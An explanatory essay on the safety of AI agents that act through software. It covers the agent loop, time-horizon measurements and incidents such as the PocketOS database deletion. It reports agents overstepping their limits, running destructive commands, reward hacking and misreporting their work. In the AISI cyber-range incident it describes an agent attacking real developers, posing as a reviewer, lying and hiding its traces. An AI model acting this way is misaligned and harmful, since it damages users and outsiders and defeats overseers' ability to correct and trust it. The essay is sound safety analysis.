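# The Safety of AI Agents That Act Through Software, as Distinct from Their Effects on Jobs

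## What a tool-using agent is, and why its safety is a separate question from jobs

An AI agent is a computer system that joins a language model, a program that generates text, to other software that turns some of that text into actions. Agents read files, run commands, send messages and pay bills. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* of a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. Agents already in use include chat assistants that execute code, browsing agents that navigate the open web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's files.

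The safety of such systems concerns how an agent can harm the person who gave it work, or someone else, while doing that work, and what evidence would justify leaving it to work unsupervised. The effect of agents on employment is a separate subject. People often treat the two as one because both arise from software's new ability to do long stretches of office work without anybody reading each step.

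### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox. The program around it, the harness, makes the connection, and the two work in a cycle:

1. The harness assembles the model's input, called the context. It contains the user's goal, any standing instructions from the organisation that runs the agent, and a description of each tool with the details that tool requires.
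2. The model generates output. If the task calls for an action, the output includes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in those details.
3. The harness checks that the tool call is well formed and, unless some rule forbids it, carries it out with credentials that the harness holds.
4. The harness adds the result to the context. This may be the text of a file, a confirmation or an error message.
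5. The model runs again on the longer context. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer with no tool call in it, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

An agent's performance depends on both the model and the harness. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls the harness a scaffold. It chooses one for each model and adjusts it before testing to remove spurious failures, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The harness also matters for safety. Every action passes through it, so it is a natural place to log, check or block what the model requests, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

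### One invoice, start to finish

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has one tool for reading messages in the accounts mailbox, one for looking up a supplier's record, and one for making payments from the company's bank account. Its standing instruction is to pay invoices that match an open order and leave everything else for the accounts clerk.

A paper merchant emails an invoice for £1,840, for forty boxes at £46 each. On its first run, the model requests the unread mail, and the harness returns the invoice as text. On its second run, the model requests the merchant's record, and the harness returns the bank account on file, an open order that matches the invoice's quantity and price, and a payment history that doesn't include this invoice number. On its third run, the model requests a payment of £1,840 to the account on file, with the invoice number as the reference.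 The harness passes this to the bank and returns the confirmation. On its fourth run, the model tells the clerk that the merchant has been paid and requests nothing further, so the loop ends. The model ran four times and made three tool calls, and only the payment changed anything outside the company.

The agent's instruction and its permission both governed that run, and they are easy to confuse. The instruction was to pay invoices that match an open order. The permission was whatever the payment tool and the bank would accept, and this company's tool accepts any amount and any account number. The agent could therefore have sent £18,400, or sent £1,840 to a stranger. An instruction is text in the model's context, and it takes effect only as far as the model follows it. Permissions depend on accounts, credentials and tools, and the model's output doesn't change them. If the agent is instructed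 to pay but lacks permission, the call fails and the merchant waits for the money. If the permission allows more than the instruction does, the company relies on the model's behaviour alone to prevent a loss.

An agent's permissions often allow far more than its task requires, because they tend to be coarse. A login that can pay one supplier, for example, can usually pay anyone. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage from an agent's failure grows directly with the trust and permissions the user grants it.

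### When output becomes action

If the company had used a chatbot, the worst the chatbot could have done with the merchant's invoice was display a wrong account number. Somebody would still have had to copy the number into the bank's website, and might have noticed the error. The agent can make the payment itself because it holds delegated authority, and the bank processes its payment exactly as it would process one the clerk had entered. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. So nobody can judge how dangerous a model's output is without knowing what the output is connected to.

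An agent also keeps the result of each step in its context and uses it in later decisions, so if the model misreads an amount in the email, the wrong amount is still there when it fills in the payment. Some agents store notes between tasks too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that once corrupt information enters such a memory, an agent can keep acting on it long after the original source is gone. If the invoice agent wrongly records in March that the merchant has changed banks, it may send April's payment to the wrong account even if every message in April's mailbox is correct.

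Anyone who has the mailbox's address can also send text to the model, and that text arrives in the same context as the company's instructions. Most of it is harmless, and the agent's job is to read it, but some of it may be instructions planted for the agent to obey, an attack known as prompt injection.

Finally, some effects cannot be undone. The invoice agent can read an email or look up a record twice without harm, and a wrong lookup wastes only a few seconds. A payment to the wrong account may be recoverable, but only if the bank acts quickly and the money is still there. Deleting the only copy of a file or sending a confidential message may also be impossible to reverse. Some tool calls are therefore more dangerous than others, and a check after the action is much less useful for a payment than for a draft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*,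 a synthesis by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 countries, that agents pose heightened reliability risks because they act directly on other systems and people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm.

### How long a task an agent can complete

How much work happens between one human look and the next depends partly on how long a task agents can manage, and here the standard measure is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needed. In its simplest form the curve is

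P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the human time and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half, which works out at e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b), so if b were 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% would have a one-hour horizon at 80%.

Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of the best model of early 2025 at around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traced the rise from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and stressed how noisy the estimates had become. METR's older tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities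 are improving rapidly*, found that on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in twenty months, though the two figures rest on different sets of tasks.

METR describes the number as a measure of a task's difficulty. It does not measure how long an agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The human times are for someone with little background on the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, so a two-hour task in METR's sense may take an experienced employee much less time. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes,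 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. This makes some of the early growth less impressive than it looked and the recent growth, if anything, more impressive.

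Measurements of work inside companies give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by type of work, with 79% success for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing the code that serves them to users. A November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. At 80% reliability, it estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI ability are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. The essay estimates that *AI 2027*, a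 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, is too high by a factor of more than 100. These comparisons use projections, not horizons that METR measured, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction of the gap is hard to dispute. The gap also fits METR's finding, reported second-hand in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

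For safety, the most important limit of the time horizon is that it counts all failed runs the same, whether the agent stopped and reported that it was stuck or went ahead and did damage. Two agents with identical horizons could therefore pose very different risks if given access to a bank account.

### The labour question and the safety question

The labour question is whose work agents replace and who gains from it, while the safety question is what an agent does as it works. The invoice agent shows how much the two can differ, though rising capability affects both and makes them easy to conflate.

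Suppose the agent pays every invoice correctly for a year, and the company dismisses two accounts clerks, who end up in worse-paid jobs. The agent has acted safely, but whether the outcome is good depends on what happens to the clerks and who keeps the savings, and improving the agent would not settle that. Now suppose the company instead moves both clerks to better-paid work settling disputes with suppliers, but the agent sends £40,000 to an account unconnected to any supplier. The effect on employment is good, but the company has lost money, and so perhaps has a supplier who was waiting to be paid and had never heard of the agent.

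An agent can also be dangerous while being much too weak to threaten anybody's job. METR's staff explain that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because the benchmark covers a narrow range of work, the human comparison is a newcomer to the project, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. To replace a clerk, an agent must do nearly everything the clerk does, including phoning an angry supplier, but it can lose the company's money by sending one payment to the wrong account. Evidence for one question is therefore a poor guide to the other. Employment figures would include the dismissed clerks but not a misdirected £40,000 payment, while a log of tool calls would show the payment but not the dismissals. The two questions overlap mainly in the human work of checking agents, since time spent checking is labour that the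 agent has not saved.

Bengio and colleagues separate agent safety from effects on jobs in the same way. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliable agents and loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Systemic risks include effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. A footnote defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and adds that the EU's AI Act uses the same term for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. On the footnote's definition, the difference is the number of agents involved, since a single agent in one company can malfunction but cannot move a labour market.

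The evidence differs too. On labour, Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about the size of future effects, and that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. On reliability, they cite failures that have already caused harm, including medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses. Most of these came from systems that gave people wrong information, not from agents that acted on it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, is relevant to both subjects. Bengio and colleagues list it among the risks to human autonomy, but it also directly threatens any safety arrangement that relies on a person to catch the agent's errors.

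### Safeguards and assurance

A safeguard makes a harm less likely or less severe. Assurance is evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will not cause a stated harm in a stated setting, so a company can have many safeguards but almost no assurance.

Suppose the company changes the payment tool to reject any payment over £5,000. This safeguard holds whatever the model generates. But if the agent then pays a false £4,900 invoice three times, the company loses £14,700 even though the limit worked as designed. The limit caps the size of each error, but it does not show how often errors happen below the cap or how many could happen before somebody notices.

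Assurance would start from a claim that could turn out false, for example that in any week the agent will send no more than £10,000 to accounts outside the supplier register. To support this claim, the bank would have to enforce a weekly limit, and someone would have to try to break it. Someone would also have to show that the agent has no other way of moving money and that it cannot alter the register. An agent that could add accounts to the register could pay anyone and still satisfy the claim. It helps that the lookup tool only reads records, but the login behind the tool may have permission to change them.

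The gap exists across the whole field. Bengio and colleagues find that current techniques lower failure rates, but no combination of them is reliable enough for critical domains. Developers often cannot predict specific failures in their own models or show that they will not occur. Assurance can also improve without any new safeguard. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" for METR's assessment of GPT-5 before release, and that the answers raised METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. The checklist made the test results more credible, to the extent that one trusts OpenAI's answers, without improving GPT-5's behavior.

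These measures have to deal with several causes of harm. Suppose the merchant's £1,840 ends up in the wrong account. The agent may have made a mistake, such as opening the record of another supplier with a similar name. It may have overstepped its authority by paying an invoice when the merchant had no open order, using an account number from an old email, to clear the mailbox, even though its own reasoning noted that such invoices were for the clerk. Or it may have followed instructions from a stranger, whose email said that the merchant had changed banks and told the agent to use the new account. The bank statement would look the same in each case, so finding out what happened requires a record of what the model read and which tool calls it made.

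## Mistakes during ordinary tasks

An agent can lose a company's data or money while doing the job its user set, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Suppose the invoice agent looks up the paper merchant and finds two suppliers with nearly the same name. It could make another tool call to see which has the open order, or ask the clerk, but the agent loop doesn't require either. If the model guesses wrong instead, the guess stays in the context as if it had been checked, and the payment goes to the wrong firm.

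Here the agent guessed a missing fact and acted before checking it. In many accidents the model also misjudges what a command will affect, for example by deleting data it believes is a test copy when live systems depend on that data.

Mistakes like these account for most of the known harm from agents in real use. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 public reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 72 verified incidents that did harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases. The agent acted on the wrong target in 23 of the 72, and in another 21 it took a high-impact action that a human process would have held for confirmation or limited. In 17 it went beyond its assigned scope or broke an explicit rule. Public reports over-represent the kinds of incidents people choose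 to write up, so these proportions may not hold for all incidents, and they don't show how often agents fail.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's coding agent deleted the live database that its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of how it happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

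The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it came across a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, a string that proves to Railway's programming interface (its API) that a request comes from an authorised account. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request with the token and the volume's identifier, and Railway's API deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

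Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy PocketOS could access was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

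Railway recovered the data. Giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer had all its data back, and that the backups had only looked gone because the deletion had cascaded to their records. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, though Abdelwahab does not specify which copy it restored from. Press accounts from before the recovery, such as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, describe part of the loss as permanent, which is out of date. Railway then changed its API so that anyone can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as its web dashboard already allowed.

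### The model's error and the infrastructure's

The model erred by treating deletion as a repair and by sending the request without finding out what the volume held. The infrastructure had separate faults: a token made for web domains could delete storage, the API carried out an irreversible request immediately, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

The database would have survived if the agent had reported the mismatch and stopped. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and could have reversed the deletion if the API had held it for 48 hours. Railway's staff knew the API had no such delay. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

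Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower scopes and that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace or project, but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. By his description, those scopes limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so even the narrowest token for managing the production system's domains might have been able to delete the production volume.

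The nine-second deletion would have caused PocketOS only a few minutes of downtime if it had had a working undo button, and the company would have lost three months of records if Railway had not recovered them. An agent's action is therefore reversible only if a copy of the data survives somewhere the agent's credentials cannot reach and somebody notices the damage before the copy expires. Crane noticed at once because his customers' systems had stopped working. A 48-hour window would help much less if an agent quietly changed a few hundred prices. Even full recovery of the database could not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

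### What the confession is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Headlines called this a confession.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. The reply came from another run of the model, whose context by then presumably held the rules, the deletion request and its result. A model can produce an apologetic explanation that fits those facts whether or not it matches what led to the earlier output. Some parts of the reply can be checked; for instance, a log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. The claim about staging is harder to check, and it matters most, because it bears on whether the agent made a mistake, by wrongly believing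 it was deleting test data, or overreached, by recognising the rule and breaking it anyway.

Agents' accounts of their own work also err in the other direction, by omitting or denying harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the final message did this in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers therefore looked for causes by experiment instead of relying on these accounts. They cut each harmful session just before the harmful step and had the same model choose the next step five times, then repeated this with one thing changed, such as an added warning about the hazard. If the warning at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not, they counted the lack of a warning as a cause. Across 208 harmful sessions, the most common causes were that the task itself called for the step (63 sessions) and that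 the agent had never seen the hazard (53). In 42 sessions, the model had the hazard in its context and acted anyway, and none of the changes helped.

### Other deletions

In most comparable cases, the agent misread an ordinary feature of its environment. Wang and colleagues list several. Anthropic's Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club. An assistant built on OpenClaw was told only to suggest which emails to delete, but when its context grew too long, it compacted the older part, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. Anthropic's Cowork handled files that Apple's iCloud stores online, with only small placeholders kept on the computer. It copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals.

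Such mistakes have continued with newer models. In July 2026, three months after the PocketOS incident, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in the Russian trade press that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of users' issue reports about coding assistants, counted 134 destructive operations and 105 failures to retrieve the right context, and traced both to agents acting on stale or incomplete information about the project.

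Some incidents reported as an agent's mistake were caused by a person. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season, but Wang and colleagues found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error. They also corrected 76 of their 253 incident records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name.

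### The arithmetic of long tasks

A simple calculation explains why people worry about long tasks in particular. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent, then the chance that all n steps succeed is

P(no errors) = p^n

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. The chance falls below 50% at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

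The model is crude, starting with the fact that an error need not be final. An agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message, reads it on the next run and tries again. Most of the errors that remain do no harm either. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs, and h the share of the rest that do damage, the chance of a harmless run is

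P(no harm) = (1 − e(1 − r)h)^n

If e = 0.01, r = 0.8 and h = 0.1, which are invented values, the chance of harm at each step is 0.0002. The chance of no harm is then 98% over 100 steps and 82% over 1,000, so length still matters, though far less than in the simple formula.

Errors are also correlated. Imagine an agent that gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and every step right in the other 99. Its average step is 99% reliable, yet it finishes 99% of its tasks without an error, not the 37% expected if errors were independent and each task had 100 steps. But trying the hundredth task again doesn't help, and neither does having a second copy of the same model check the work. Real agents seem to be closer to this case than to independent errors. Of the 208 harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues examined, only 14 were rare slips, meaning that the same model usually avoided the harm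 when it chose the step again. METR similarly found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others of similar length. An agent's record on a thousand easy tasks may therefore be poor evidence of how it will handle the first task that contains a hazard it cannot recognise.

### Agents that press on regardless

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard as a person would. The study, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Riverside, was presented at the ICLR machine learning conference. It defines blind goal-directedness as a bias towards pursuing the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe, reliable or appropriate in context. The researchers wrote 90 tasks on simulated Ubuntu desktops, 30 for each of three patterns of this bias, and ran nine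 models with at most 15 steps per task. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the agent showed an intention to take the undesired action and whether it carried that action out in full.

| Pattern | Example | Intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored context | Post a file's text as a comment, when the text is a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing under ambiguity | Run "a script" that tidies a folder containing two scripts | 74.0% | 42.6% |
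| Contradictory or impossible goal | Create a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

Agents intended undesirable actions in 80% of trials and completed them in 41%. The second figure is not a rate of damage, because some of the completed actions harm nobody. One task, for example, has the agent scroll through YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago. Guessing under ambiguity is the pattern closest to the PocketOS deletion. In the task with two scripts, agents often guessed from the file names and ran one without opening it, and the script deleted all the files.

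The rates do not describe everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably elicited the behaviour. They checked the judge against human labels on only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1, and the two agreed 93.75% of the time. The comparisons between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of undesired intentions, at 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 95.5%. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, showed them in 88.8% of tasks but was too weak to carry them out in more than 17.7%. Adding instructions to pause and reflect before each step cut the average rate of undesired intentions from 80.8% to 61.4%. Some models noted the danger but went ahead anyway. One wrote that a permission setting would expose the user's confidential files and recommended a safer one, then applied the unsafe setting.

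### Measurements on newer agents

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested what agents do when an instruction is vague. They built 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code project, and wrote 32 versions of each request. The environment and the correct action stayed the same, but the versions varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. A program compared the system before and after each run, so no model had to judge the result.

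In tests of five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the agents touched the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-target errors. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to shared systems. This is the more worrying result, because a careful person would slow down at that point. The error rates are high partly because of the test design, in which 30 of the 32 versions left the action or the target less than fully specified and the agents could not ask for approval of individual commands.

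Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 real incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the supposed cause. One was a 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the rebuilt version, an agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests recreate a table in the live database, so running the tests to check the fix deletes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Across all the rebuilt incidents, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

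In 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's own text never identified the hazard as one, even though in 64 of them a tool result had revealed it before the agent acted. Warning Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the hazard and its consequence after each tool result cut harm to one session in 40. When the message stated only the fact, without the consequence, the model caused harm in 58% of sessions.

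To check their harness against deployed products, Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the destructive incidents through OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and through Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both without approval prompts. Both products repeated the iCloud deletion every time and did no harm in the other nine incidents. Each product had three harmful sessions out of 30, compared with three and four out of 30 for the same two models in the researchers' harness.

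### Whether better models will solve this

Error rates on known hazards are falling. When Wang and colleagues tested models on 63 rebuilt incidents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Some older accidents, including a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet, now recur only with older or weaker models. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as causing data loss. On this evidence, a better model would have avoided some of these accidents.

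The objection is that as agents become more reliable, people trust them with more. Suppose the invoice agent misdirects one payment in 1,000 and the average payment is £1,840. The expected loss is £1.84 per payment. A better model misdirects one in 10,000, so the company lets it pay building contractors too, and the average payment rises to £50,000. The expected loss is now £5 per payment, although the agent makes a tenth as many errors. Longer tasks can have a similar effect. As METR's time horizon grew from 50 minutes to 27 hours, agents' failures per hour of work fell sharply. But a user who always hands over tasks at the 50% horizon still sees half of them fail, with far more work at stake each time. Crane makes the point more simply by noting that PocketOS was already using Anthropic's flagship model.

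Some toolmakers argue that the agent is not the main problem. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that such disasters are failures of tools, and that people should be able to delegate a database to an agent without risking everything in it. His employer, Prisma, which sells database software, has stopped its older tool from offering to reset a database, and the tool now refuses the most destructive commands from agents until a human consents. Prisma has a commercial interest in this view, but the experiments partly support it. Wang and colleagues found that differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. But those models were close contemporaries, so the comparison understates how much difference a new generation might make.

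Wang and colleagues found 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but their catalogue does not record how many tasks agents finished without harm. The rise could come from wider use, more reporting, broader permissions or worse behaviour, and the counts alone cannot show which.

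## Agents that exceed their instructions to finish a task

It is unclear whether the agent in the PocketOS deletion made a mistake or overreached, but other cases are clearer. Overreach means knowingly going beyond the scope of a task. Here, "knowingly" means only that the agent acted even though the limit was in the model's context or the model's own text had acknowledged it. Researchers disagree about what such conduct shows about a model's goals, and the disagreement sharpened in the summer of 2026, when agents being tested attacked real people and companies.

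### Why a shortcut can pay better than stopping

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. This teaches persistence, which is much of what makes an agent useful. An agent that gave up at the first error message would never finish an hour-long task.

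Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer did not intend. It is possible because the score only approximates what the developer wants. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or rewrite the tests. Both earn the same score if only passing tests count, and rewriting the tests is often easier.

Very hard tasks make this worse, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose success scores 1 and everything else, including an honest report of failure, scores 0. Let p be the chance of succeeding by permitted means, q the chance that a forbidden shortcut passes the check, c the chance that the scorer catches the shortcut, and L the penalty when it does. The shortcut then earns more on average than honest work if

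q − cL > p

With invented values of q = 0.2, c = 0.05 and L = 1, the shortcut earns a reward of 0.15. Honest work earns far more on a task the agent can do properly 90% of the time. On an impossible task, the chance of success p is zero, so honest work and stopping both earn nothing, and the agent does best by taking the shortcut. A developer could fix this by giving a reward of 0.3 for accurately reporting failure, but that would also teach the agent to give up whenever its chance of success fell below 30%.

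Training shapes general tendencies, so an agent that learns to search for any way to finish a scored task may do the same in work that nobody scores. Suppose an invoice agent has to clear a mailbox and one bill matches no order. The agent has no permitted way to pay that bill, but the payment tool still works, so it may pay the bill anyway.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach and for deception, meaning steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. Each scale has four tiers based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, from staying within the task's bounds to resisting an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier,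 although seven of the cases come from that model's own system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks.

Twenty-five cases involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

These figures are not rates, because METR did not choose the cases at random from agents' work and there is no count of the tasks that agents finished within bounds. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do. Its staff found more than 100 solutions they judged to be cheating and, after a quick review, kept the ones that interested them most. METR found another 24 by searching public documents with an AI agent and keeping incidents that had enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that publishes frank accounts of its models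 will therefore have more cases in the catalogue than one that publishes nothing. Companies shared the last two cases anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

METR believes most of the public cases in the catalogue occurred in real use, which shows that agents overreach and conceal it outside tests as well. METR also found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an incident whose traces an agent had erased would be unlikely to reach the list, and METR accepts that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

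### The AI Security Institute incident

The best-documented case came a few weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public cannot use the models without these filters.

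On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model available only to approved organisations, took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

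In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for projects that resembled the theme of the exercise. It chose one unrelated to the test and treated its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, as part of the exercise. It then submitted malicious code disguised as an ordinary bug fix. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a second account that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When another GitHub user flagged the change as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and swapped in a new version of the malicious code while publicly claiming to have corrected an accident. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

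The agent also wrote to people directly, trying to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details in public with an offer to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used those details.

AISI attributes all of this to the agent's attempts to complete its task, and names several contributing causes. The agent kept looking for a way through after the intended routes had failed. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI had left internet access open and relied on general security monitoring because it had no real-time monitoring specific to the evaluation. The agents had not been told to leave outsiders alone. AISI says such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models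 with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. The prompt also encouraged persistence. According to a reader's comment on a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, it included the words "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work".

The task looked impossible only because of the mistake in the prompt. That mistake cannot explain every case, because in some runs the agent overreached even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

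People stopped the worst of the agents' actions. The maintainer refused the malicious change despite pressure from the fake accounts, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided through human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

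Earlier the same month, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of OpenAI agents trying to do well on a test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Did the agent take its targets for real people?

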